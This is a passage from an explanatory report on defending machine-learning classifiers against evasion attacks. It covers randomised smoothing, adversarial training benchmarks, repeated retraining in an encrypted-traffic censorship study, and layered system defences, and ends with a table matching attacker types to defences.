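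### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against small changes to an input in any direction. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A slight change to the input hardly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it hardly changes how often each answer appears.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p_A$ of noisy copies falls in the most common class and $p_B$ in the next. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, the first class keeps at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$ of the vote, and the second gets at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. The two are equal when

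$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

No change smaller than this radius can alter the result. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker could change one value by 0.64, or all of them by about 0.012, without changing the result. The defender usually trains the network once on noisy images, but must then classify many noisy copies of every input. More noise gives a larger radius but also blurs the details that the classifier needs.

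The radius is much less useful for files and text. An attacker has to keep an altered photograph looking the same, but Gimenez and colleagues point out that nobody looks at the bytes of a program. The attacker can add megabytes as long as the program still runs. If each feature is recorded as yes or no, changing one moves the input a distance of 1, which is already beyond the radius of 0.64. Changing ten moves it about 3.2, and a guarantee at that distance with the same noise would require the classifier to give the same label to all but about one in 8 billion noisy copies. Other versions of smoothing suit files better, but Gimenez and colleagues note that one designed for Windows malware significantly lowered accuracy and still covered only small changes.

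### What adversarial training achieves now

Adversarial training also aims to make classifiers resist attacks before they happen, but it doesn't provide a proof of robustness. It works on image classifiers, but it still lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared many hardened models under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Images | Change allowed per pixel value | Correct under attack | Correct without attack | Ordinary model without attack |
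|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 levels | 27–64% | 82–94% | 99.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 levels | 26–64% | 50–84% | 93.6% |

The ranges cover only the models in the comparison, so they don't show the best possible result. Hardened models still lost substantial accuracy on ordinary images when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same design. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which larger models and more data improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with a ceiling near 90%, partly because some altered images fool people too. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes another method, which added five percentage points to one model's accuracy under attack, also with a modest loss on ordinary images.

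Gimenez and colleagues trained malware detectors on 1,033 altered Windows programs. About 95% of attacks then failed, and the detectors ranked ordinary files as well as before. However, the test attacks came from the same software package as the training examples, so the result is little evidence of how well the detectors would resist other methods.

A defender may still want a hardened model even if it is far from perfect. In the test of Blacklight, adversarial training stopped no attacks on its own, but adding it to a query detector nearly halved the number of attacks that succeeded.

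### When both sides keep retraining

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tested repeated retraining on classifiers of encrypted internet traffic. The censor can't read the contents of a connection, but his classifier can identify the application from the sizes, directions and timing of the connection's first 30 packets. The evader wants a blocked application to look like a particular allowed one. He can make packets larger or delay them, but he can't shrink them, send them early or change their direction.

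In each of four rounds, the evader trained a new program to alter his traffic. The censor then trained a new classifier on the original data and an equal amount of the altered traffic, correctly labelled. Wu and colleagues measured targeted evasion, the share of altered connections that the classifier misclassified as the chosen application.

| | Before retraining | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
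|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted evasion | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| Reduction, in percentage points | | 19.6 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 3.3 |

Each improvement was a little over half the one before. If that pattern continued, evasion would level off at about 39%, so further rounds would help the censor very little. Wu and colleagues argue that the classifier could catch the remaining cases only by drawing its boundary more tightly around allowed traffic, which would increase the risk of false positives. They don't report false positive rates for the four rounds, so the size of this risk is unknown.

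Retraining worked much better against less adaptable attackers. The success rate of a method that applied the same changes to every connection fell from 18.4% to 5.5% in two rounds, and the rates of two stronger methods fell from about 60% to 17% in four. The censor might have done better against NetGuise by keeping the altered traffic from all earlier rounds, as Li and colleagues' retraining algorithm does. He kept only the latest round's traffic, so each new classifier could miss altered traffic that the previous one had learned to detect.

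The experiment also favoured the evader, because he could examine all 30 packets before changing the first. When he had to alter each packet as it arrived, without seeing the next, the targeted evasion rate averaged 33.2% on one dataset and 5.6% on another, even against a classifier that had never been retrained on altered traffic.

Giving the classifier more packets achieved as much as four rounds of retraining. When the censor trained a classifier on the first 50 packets instead of 30, evasion fell to 43.6%, and with 100 packets it fell to 26.1%. Performance on ordinary traffic stayed about the same, but the censor had to wait longer before blocking a connection. The evader altered only the first 30 packets in this test, and one who knew about the change could alter more. Training the classifier only on packet direction, which the evader can't change, cut evasion to 2.7%, but the F1 score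 on ordinary traffic dropped from 97.2 to 41.5.

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, retrained support vector machines for up to 20 rounds on samples that an attacker had altered. They worked mainly with artificial data in two well-separated groups. The average error on ordinary data rose from 0.02% to roughly 50%, and some of the old attacks still worked. They conclude that such retraining is unsuitable for safety-critical uses of these models.

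Their result is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that retraining must fail. They labelled every altered sample "malicious", and if some had started out harmless, the labels alone could explain much of the damage. Their simplest model, a support vector machine, kept its accuracy on ordinary data but gained little robustness. Hidost, also a support vector machine, became much harder to evade after retraining on altered PDFs that still worked, and it ranked ordinary files almost as well as before. It is also unclear how much computing retraining needs, because their paper reports exponential growth in its abstract but a linear increase in training time in its results.

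Retraining can still be the quickest fix for a known attack, as it was for safeguard classifiers that learned from one example and its variants. Replacing a model without changing what it learns from is less promising because the attacker can train copies of the new model, as the Gmail study found.

### The classifier as part of a system

Eykholt and colleagues question whether a classifier has to resist nearly every attack. They found that all 31 evasion defences in a popular software library either changed the model or filtered its inputs. Researchers tested such defences against an attacker with unlimited access. A real attacker first has to get access, learn about the system and avoid being noticed, and a defender can stop the attack at any of these steps.

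One example is a published attack on a hospital's system for detecting improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the model and at least 30% of a week's access records, or about 24,700 entries. Doctors in one survey saw an average of 20 patients a day, so even one who worked all seven days would know of only about 140 entries. Anyone with access to the model and that many records probably works in the IT department and could bypass the detector altogether, which is a more serious problem for the hospital than a weakness in its classifier.

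An imperfect classifier can be enough if something else limits the number of attempts. Suppose it stops 90% of evasive messages, and a check on accounts independently stops 80% of the rest. Each evasive message then has a 2% chance of getting through. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, but if the system locks him out after five, his chance is under 10%. Facebook's layered system worked on the same principle. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes a defence that won a malware contest by combining a monotone model with signatures and a monitor for suspicious queries.

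The usual objection is that attackers have repeatedly broken defences that relied on secrecy. Eykholt and colleagues reply that discovering the secret takes effort and may expose the attacker, which gives the defender time to respond. But they accept that a robust model is necessary against an attacker who already has a working evasive input. Their argument is also weaker where one success could do great harm, as with instructions for making weapons, because the defender may respond too late.

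The table matches each type of attacker with the defences that suit him best.

| Attacker | Most useful defences | Training needed | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses without studying the model | Narrow rules, better parsers, labels from users' reports | Often none | New tricks, until somebody notices them |
| Searches by querying the live system | Rate limits, hidden answers, query detection | None for the classifier | Slow searches spread over many accounts |
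| Has the model or a close copy | Adversarial training, or smoothing for small changes to images | Once, before deployment | Changes larger than or different from those covered |
| Adds harmless content | Monotone classifier with features that padding can't lower | Once, plus updates for ordinary drift | Malware that hides or removes suspicious features |
| Hides malicious content | Parser that uncovers it, or new features | None for a parser change that keeps the same features; otherwise retraining | New ways of hiding |
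| Reuses a finished evasive input | Signature, rule or moved threshold; retraining on variants | None at first | Variants that differ enough |
| Adapts after every update | Repeated retraining, together with inputs he can't easily change | Repeated | A remainder that shrinks more slowly each round |
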